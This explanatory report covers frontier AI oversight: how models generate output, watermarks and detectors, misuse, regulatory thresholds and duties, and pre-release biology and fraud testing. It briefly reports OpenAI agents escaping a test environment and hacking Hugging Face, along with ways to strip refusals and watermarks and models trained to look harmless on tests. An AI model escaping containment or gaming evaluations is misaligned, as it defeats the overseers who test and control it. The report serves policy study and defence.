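# Overseeing the most powerful generative AI models and detecting the misuse of what they produce

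## How generative models work, how they are misused and how their output can be recognised

A generative model is an artificial intelligence system that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt, the instruction a user gives it. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and the image generator Midjourney both run on such models. The organisation that develops a system or places it on the market is its provider, and a business, school or individual that uses it in its own work is a deployer. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time, and much of the argument about oversight concerns them.

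The output of generative models is now hard to tell from human work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, cites an experiment in which people mistook text from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Governments and companies can act before a model's release, by examining it and limiting who gets it, or afterwards, by recognising its output and stopping the people who abuse it. What they can achieve at either point depends a good deal on how the models work.

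### How a language model writes

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token on the list. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

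*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with only four possible tokens. The text so far is "refund order please", and a customer-service system can continue by looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification or denying the request. The model's scores for these are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and divides each result by their total, 19.13. The resulting probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

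The decoder then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the look-up, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation, one between 0.839 and 0.981 selects the question, and a higher number selects the denial. If the draw is 0.70, the system escalates the case, even though the model assigned the look-up about three times the probability of escalation.

A decoder can also skip the draw and take the top token every time. This makes the output repeatable but often repetitive, which is one reason for sampling. Between these extremes, operators adjust a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax step. The probabilities below are Hydari and Iqbal's for the same four scores.

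| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.79 |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how much freedom the model has in choosing the next token. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) gives the general formula for a probability distribution as H = −Σ p log p, which is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and with four tokens it peaks at 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) divides entropy by the maximum for the number of tokens, so the measure always runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the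 middle row of the table scores 0.69.

Entropy matters because a provider can hide a mark in text only where the model had a real choice. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a model has a lot of freedom when it makes up a story for children, less when it writes a program that has to work, and none when it recites the Declaration of Independence. A correct copy of the Declaration has the same words whether a person or a model produced it, so no analysis of the words can reveal their origin.

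The number of possible texts grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. Nobody can identify machine text by checking it against a list of everything a model might write, so detection has to rely on statistics. False statements are not much of a clue to machine authorship either. Training rewards a language model for assigning high probability to the text in its training data, and Aboulalaâ points out that high probability means a passage is typical, not necessarily correct.

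### How an image model makes a picture

Most current generators of images, audio and video use a method called diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to a real picture step by step until only static is left, following a fixed procedure that involves no learning. The network learns to reverse this process by estimating the noise that the software added to a picture. *Image Generation Models* (2026) attributes much of the method's success to training the network to estimate noise.

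To make a new picture, the system starts from pure static and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise. The user's prompt steers each step, so the static gradually turns into, say, a cat on a sofa. Different starting static produces a different cat. A picture also contains many pixel values that can change slightly without any visible effect, and Srinivasan concludes that images are generally easier to mark than text.

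### A company's service and open weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. When people use it through a company's service, that file stays on computers the company controls. Users type into a website or app, or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and some providers also let customers adapt the model through the API. The company can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and correct a fault for every user at once.

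With open weights, the developer publishes the weights file, and anyone can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. This has considerable benefits, since researchers can study the model directly, small organisations can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how users can retrain such a model to undo its refusals without being monitored. The developer cannot recall the copies. Srinivasan also notes that where the decoder marks the output, a user who has downloaded the model may need to remove only a few lines of code to switch the marking off.

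*International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, at the end of 2025, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a refusal by a company's service delays a user by some months, until a comparable open model is available that the user can run without going through a company.

### The main misuses

Fraudsters use generated messages, voices and video to trick people into sending money or giving up passwords. Others impersonate real people, which *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) defines as taking on a person's identity and acting in that person's name. Some users turn photographs of real people, overwhelmingly women and girls, into sexual images without their consent. Political actors spread generated propaganda while hiding who is behind it. Students hand in a model's work as their own, and researchers may do the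 same with papers or peer reviews.

It is uncertain how common these misuses are, and the evidence varies widely between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Reported incidents involving generated content have risen since 2021, but the counts depend on what victims and journalists report, and many fraud victims stay quiet out of embarrassment. As for propaganda, generated text shifts opinions in experiments about as well as text by non-expert humans, but providers who investigated real influence operations on their systems found little sign that people shared the material widely. This may be partly because getting content in front of an audience often costs more than producing it.

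Most of these misuses deceive someone about where the content came from, so recognising machine output helps against them. It helps much less with sexual images, which harm the person they depict even when every viewer knows a machine made them.

### Three ways to recognise machine output

A watermark is a pattern that the provider's software adds to content during generation, for example by biasing the random choice of tokens. Readers and viewers should not notice the pattern, but software with the right key or decoder can test for it later.

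A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, stored with the file under an industry standard called C2PA. Software can check the signature to see whether anyone has tampered with the record, provided that the record is still attached.

Unmarked detection means judging from the content alone, without a watermark or credential, whether a machine made it. The usual tool is another machine-learning model that looks for small, systematic differences between human and machine work.

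Watermarks and credentials on generated content both need the provider's cooperation, and a watermark detector normally works only on output from models whose watermark it can recognise. Some providers now use both watermarks and credentials. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes how Anthropic embeds a watermark in text from its Claude models and attaches signed C2PA records to generated files, to comply with European Union law. OpenAI is also introducing text watermarks under EU rules, though its October 2026 document *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls the technology early and its limitations significant.

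A missing signal is weak evidence that a file was not generated by AI. OpenAI tells users of its checking tool that a file without a signal may still come from its models, because the file may predate the marking, an upload may have stripped the record, or compression may have degraded the watermark. The file may also come from another company's model. Unmarked detection does not depend on providers and can be applied to the output of open-weight models. However, the differences it relies on are likely to shrink as models improve, which is why Srinivasan doubted that such detectors would become reliable over time.

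### How to measure a detector's errors

Detectors generally produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as machine-made. In this invented example, a detector sorts 100 human texts and 100 machine texts into four bands.

| Detector's score | Human texts | Machine texts | False positive rate if the cut-off is here | True positive rate if the cut-off is here |
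|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1 | 60 | 1% | 60% |
| High | 4 | 20 | 5% | 80% |
| Medium | 15 | 12 | 20% | 92% |
| Low | 80 | 8 | 100% | 100% |

The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector wrongly flags, and the true positive rate is the share of machine-made items that it correctly flags. With the cut-off at "high", the detector flags the top two bands, which contain 80 of the 100 machine texts and 5 of the 100 human texts. A lower cut-off catches more machine texts but also wrongly flags more human ones. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same cut-off.

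AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all possible cut-offs in one number. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calculating it from the table means pairing every machine text with every human text, which gives 10,000 pairs, and counting a tie as half. Each of the 60 machine texts in the top band outranks 99 human texts and ties with one, so the band contributes 60 × 99.5 = 5,970. The other bands add 1,940, 1,050 and 320, for a total of 9,280 out of 10,000, or an AUROC of about 0.93.

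A detector can have a good AUROC and still be bad for some purposes. Suppose a second detector puts 85 machine texts and 5 human texts in its top band, then 7 and 5, 4 and 10, and 4 and 80 in the three bands below. Its AUROC is 0.94, slightly better than that of the detector in the table. But even its strictest cut-off wrongly flags 5 in every 100 human writers, so a school that will tolerate only one should prefer the detector in the table.

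Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Srinivasan thinks a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education or spam filtering. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The probability that a flagged text is machine-made also depends on what share of the texts checked are machine-made.

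### The same request from different people

Even a perfect detector would show only where content came from, not what its maker intended, and a provider has to set its rules before it can know that intention. A request to clone a voice may come from a patient who is losing the ability to speak or from someone planning to impersonate the patient in a call to their bank. A security team that wants a convincing fake email for staff training may type the same prompt as a thief.

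Helpful and harmful uses often also depend on the same underlying ability. In one experiment summarised in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conversations with a language model reduced 2,190 participants' belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still present two months later. A propagandist would want the same ability to change settled beliefs. Training a model to be less persuasive would probably weaken both uses, just as training it to refuse every question about hacking would prevent it from helping people who defend networks.

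A company that runs a model as a service can learn from how people use it and tighten or loosen its rules accordingly. A developer that publishes the model's weights decides only once, for both experimenters and abusers, before it can see how either group will use the model.

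## Deciding which models need oversight and who provides it

Developers decide when to release a model, but other people bear much of the harm if they decide badly. A government that wants to influence these decisions must choose which models to oversee and what to require of their developers. Anderljung and colleagues gave an influential early answer in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and the abilities soon spread to other developers. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and take powers to enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. Much of the debate since then has been about how many of these measures governments should adopt.

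### Tests for coverage

The most common test for whether a model needs oversight is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter, per token of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25.

| Rule | Which models it covers | Does the developer's size matter? |
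|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others that the European Commission designates | No |
| California's SB 53 | General models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | Yes: the fullest duties start above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same 10^26 line | Yes: the same $500 million line |
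| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Models above a secret threshold on government hacking tests | No |

A company can measure training compute and can calculate it before training begins, so it knows early whether a law will apply. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls a compute threshold a screen, not a definition of risk. A company can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. A little extra training at the end can also change what a model can do while adding little to total compute, so counting fine-tuning, as SB 53 does, helps only somewhat.

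A compute threshold can also cover too many models, because a costly training run may produce an unremarkable model, and more models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The EU allows a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing 10^25, and the Commission can adjust the figure. California's SB 53 is less flexible. An earlier draft gave the attorney general power to make rules, but the final version only requires the state's technology department to send recommendations to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) explains. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for being hard to update.

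Revenue tests exempt small companies from oversight, as intended, but they also exempt a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has not sold anything yet, even if its model is as capable as any other company's. They can also be too strict, because a small research group inside a very large company counts as large.

Measured capability comes closest to what an overseer cares about. Testing can identify a small, efficient model that is good at breaking into computers and exclude a huge one that is not. However, it covers only the abilities tested. A model that gave expert help with making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the American threshold. Developers also find out late whether a model needs oversight, because they must first have one good enough to test.

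The remaining option is to let officials decide case by case. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. This is useful for catching models that a numerical threshold misses, but it depends on someone noticing them, and officials can abuse their discretion. De Mooy would keep a public compute or capability screen and add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for significant later training, and a review of how widely the developer releases the model, including whether it publishes the weights. This combination seems better than any single test, but it would still miss risks that arise when several models work together as agents, since nearly all current rules apply to one model at a time.

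### What covered developers owe

*Publishing plans and reporting incidents.* SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves most decisions to the developer but requires it to explain them. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers of any size that cross the compute threshold must publish a shorter report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

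The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. New York's version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a similar law. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

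The weakness is that a company can publish a poor plan and follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE bill as it stood in November 2025, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's later amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's.

*Duties to a regulator.* The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter write a risk framework, decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and send the Commission a report on each model. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and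 xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. These duties are separate from the act's labelling rules in Article 50.

*Registration.* A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed, or will cross, the compute threshold, which amounts to registration. This costs little and lets a government know who is training which models, but it doesn't make anything safer by itself.

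*Government testing before release.* Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that developers choose to share. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to create them, and testing remained voluntary. A voluntary scheme can start at once and change as the science does, but a company can withdraw, and may be most tempted to when it expects a bad result.

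*Licensing.* A developer would need a licence before releasing a model. This is the only proposal here that reliably stops a company that is unwilling to hold back a dangerous model, assuming the tests find the danger. It also gives the licensing body a great deal of power over what the public can use. In the United States, licensing faces a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting open release or API access would be a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication, which American courts rarely permit. They think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so the outcome of a court case is hard to predict.

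Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Specialist certifiers might keep up with the technology better than a ministry would. But they would compete for the business of the companies they judge, and victims of misuse would lose a route to compensation even though certification might do little to protect them.

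California has adopted part of this idea. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor's description of the two laws does not mention a shield from lawsuits.

Outside scrutiny can be ineffective no matter who provides it. In 2023 Anderljung and another group of colleagues proposed six conditions for effective scrutiny, called ASPIRE: access to the model and to information about it, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence from the developer, resources, and expertise. These conditions are useful for comparing schemes. For example, an academic with a public login has independence and perhaps expertise but little access, while a consultant whom the developer pays and can drop has excellent access but doubtful independence.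 ASPIRE does not specify who should act on the findings, so it complements the other proposals but cannot replace them.

### The US order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted who could use it. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An earlier draft had reportedly asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against China, and the signed version cut the period to 30 days.

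The process in the order runs as follows.

1. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
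4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to the partners, not to the public, and the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with the partners. The order states that it gives no power to create mandatory licensing but, as Arnold & Porter note, does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part.

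Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but backed by a substantial apparatus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways that apparatus could miss something: major developers may decline to participate, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

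Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but did not publish it. It was still unavailable on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

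Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, for the Center for American Progress, makes the argument at greater length, based mainly on two events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version, but the models went offline for everyone, for 19 days according to De Mooy. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

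The Anthropic case shows that the government can take a model away from the public, but the government did so through export controls, before the framework existed. The OpenAI case is better evidence for Conner's claim because the company changed its launch at officials' request and then waited for their approval. Outsiders can't tell what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, though the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, largely agrees in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which calls the system involuntary.

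Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. If that is right, the present system works only as long as no developer sues, and a developer with a model waiting for clearance has good reason not to sue.

### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, reviews California's law a year after its passage. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose what they know while the state builds the means to check it.

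Singer and colleagues find that risks which were hypothetical when California's law passed are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown flaws in software and broken into outside databases. The researchers regard the law as a critical first step, and New York and Illinois have already used it as a model. But they conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents to government, and a response to AI systems that may one day automate AI research altogether. Basic choices also remain open, including which companies the rules should cover and how much detail a published framework needs.

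OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, but California decided that the incident fell below its AI safety law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions help explain this decision. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody usually does not qualify. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to gather early evidence, because the most informative incidents often stop short of disaster.

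Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Pho's outlet that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the original version, SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards written by the state, compulsory independent testing throughout training and use, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. These proposals are not law, and a shutdown order could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight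 model.

### One model under each set of rules

Northgate is an invented company whose language model, Alder, has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, this training takes 9 × 10^25 operations. Northgate then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to train Alder to reason, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The company had revenue of $320 million last year and sells access to Alder in Europe and the United States.

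In the EU, Alder passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold about a ninth of the way through its first stage of training. Northgate can calculate this beforehand, so it must notify the Commission early. It must then meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, regardless of its modest revenue.

California's law applies to Alder only because the reasoning stage pushed its training compute past 10^26 operations. Northgate must publish a short report when it releases the model and report any critical safety incident, but it doesn't have to publish a risk framework because its revenue is below $500 million. If its revenue passes $500 million this year, the framework requirement will apply next year, even though the model is the same. New York's act uses the same revenue threshold, so it will not require a framework from Northgate at its present size either.

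The federal order uses none of these figures. If the NSA finds that Alder is good enough at hacking, officials will invite Northgate to hand it over for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Northgate is formally free to decline. Under Britain's voluntary approach, the AI Security Institute could ask to test Alder and Northgate could refuse.

Licensing would make Northgate wait for approval before launch, no matter how cooperative it was. Under Ball's scheme, Northgate could pay a certifier and gain some protection from lawsuits, or skip certification and accept the ordinary risk of being sued.

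If a competitor built an equally good hacking model with 8 × 10^24 operations, the model would fall below the EU's threshold and far below California's. It would come under oversight only if the competitor submitted it to the NSA's tests or the Commission designated it.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that oversight protects the largest companies from competition. If rules apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the cost of paperwork is probably not the main problem. A training run of that size costs about $140 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A company with that budget can afford to write a safety framework. Heavier duties that delay a release are a bigger concern, because a month's delay hurts a start-up with one product more than a company with twenty.

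Who gets to see and shape the rules matters more. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to ask that it be published. Publishing it would remove the advantage of early access, with few drawbacks.

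Officials do have a reason for secrecy, since a public hacking test would show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to look harmless on it. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points to decades of export rules for encryption, in which the government published the key lengths that triggered controls and kept its assessment methods secret. The same division would work here. The government could also publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. But De Mooy reports that, days after the order, the administration told its own AI testing centre to stop publishing assessments.

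Secrecy also makes mistakes and favouritism harder to catch. About 100 organisations have early access, and nobody has published how officials chose them. Conner imagines an administration giving a new model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Liu would use federally funded research centres as outside assessors because they have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The national standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners, and the government would still make the final decisions. This arrangement would meet most of the ASPIRE conditions without publishing the tests.

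Enforcement is weak in several of these schemes. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. But the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them. Defenders of transparency laws reply that companies face more than fines, because employees, journalists and investors can check a company's conduct against its published promises. This is plausible for companies that care about their reputation, but published promises give little protection against a company that does not.

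Finally, oversight can take useful tools away from people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, universities, hospitals and banks that relied on them had no warning and no published process for regaining access. Rules can also keep models out of a market without banning them. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, though regulation may not always be the reason.

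De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit on reviews, with release as the default when it expires. To withhold a model after that, a government would have to cite its legal authority and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. Conner would let Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Both proposals accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release, but they would make it harder to do so quietly or for long. These limits seem a reasonable condition for letting governments keep the power.

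## Reviewing a model for harm before release

Anyone deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know how much it would help people do harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage assessment in which a developer's staff first measure what the model can do and then judge its safeguards. Outside reviewers can check either stage. Before measuring anything, a reviewer has to choose a specific misuse and a fair comparison.

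### The misuse and the comparison

Before testing whether a model could help criminals, a reviewer has to specify who might misuse it, what they want to do and what currently stops them. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It found that the model often discussed dangerous topics in general terms while withholding practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit the help a novice got. A review that considered only novices would have missed SecureBio's other concern, that an experienced biologist might still benefit from advice on where to direct their research.

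Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people can already do with existing tools. The comparison matters because much of what a model can explain is already in textbooks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models, but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

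Suppose Northgate, the invented company from the previous section, wants to know how much its model Alder would help a fraudster write emails that trick people into giving up passwords. In a test, 8% of volunteers fall for emails that people wrote unaided, 12% for emails from an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and 13% for Alder's. Because fraudsters can already use the open-weight model, Alder's marginal risk is the increase of one percentage point over that model, not the increase of five over unaided writing. One percentage point would still mean 10,000 more victims for every million emails.

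Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a growing risk. If five companies in turn release models that each raise fraudsters' success rate by one percentage point, the rate climbs from 12% to 17%, yet every company can truthfully call its own contribution small. A reviewer can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine. Some companies would loosen the standard further with a "marginal-risk clause", under which a provider could consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors had started to do so. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the EU's AI Office told companies in July that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence.

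### Three kinds of evidence

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat on every new version of a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the questions it answered, compared with 21.6% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Models used to score below experts, which was some reassurance. A high score is harder to interpret, because the test measures what the model knows and not what a person could accomplish with it.

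In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as misusers and question the model freely. For the GPT-5.5 review, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours doing this. They noticed that answers that steered away from a dangerous request sometimes still contained useful information. Counting refusals alone would have missed this. But the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and a determined misuser may have far more time.

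Controlled trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, because they compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. Google DeepMind used this approach to study deception in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, and in one version the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. A control group made the same decisions using printed-style information cards. The researchers compared changes in the groups' beliefs and behaviour to see how much more the model swayed people than static information did. A comparison with a human manipulator would also help in estimating marginal risk, since fraudsters can already manipulate people without a model.

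### A trial in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, separate software that blocks dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

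Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. The trial could not narrow this range much because only nine people completed the core tasks.

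The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill that no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that this explains only part of the gap. In the gene-cloning task, the original analysis counted 56 participants who used models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many had requested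 several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 41% of them succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The trial is therefore good evidence about models from mid-2025 but only weak evidence that a model released now is safe. Any trial that takes months will have this problem. METR, a research organisation that worked on the study, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says companies launched four new frontier models while it was running (METR, 2026). METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. It accepts that this works only when a company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten them afterwards, so it has a stronger reason to wait for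 the trial.

### Testing the safeguards

A reviewer should test the model both with and without its safeguards, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues. Testing only the finished product can hide how much the model's safety depends on those safeguards. The danger from ordinary users can be exaggerated if the reviewer tests only the unprotected model.

Safeguards can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures both, using 542 prompts that experts sorted by risk. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Refusing more is not always an improvement. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block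 about 85% fewer biology requests, because the safeguards were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic kept its restrictions on dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology.

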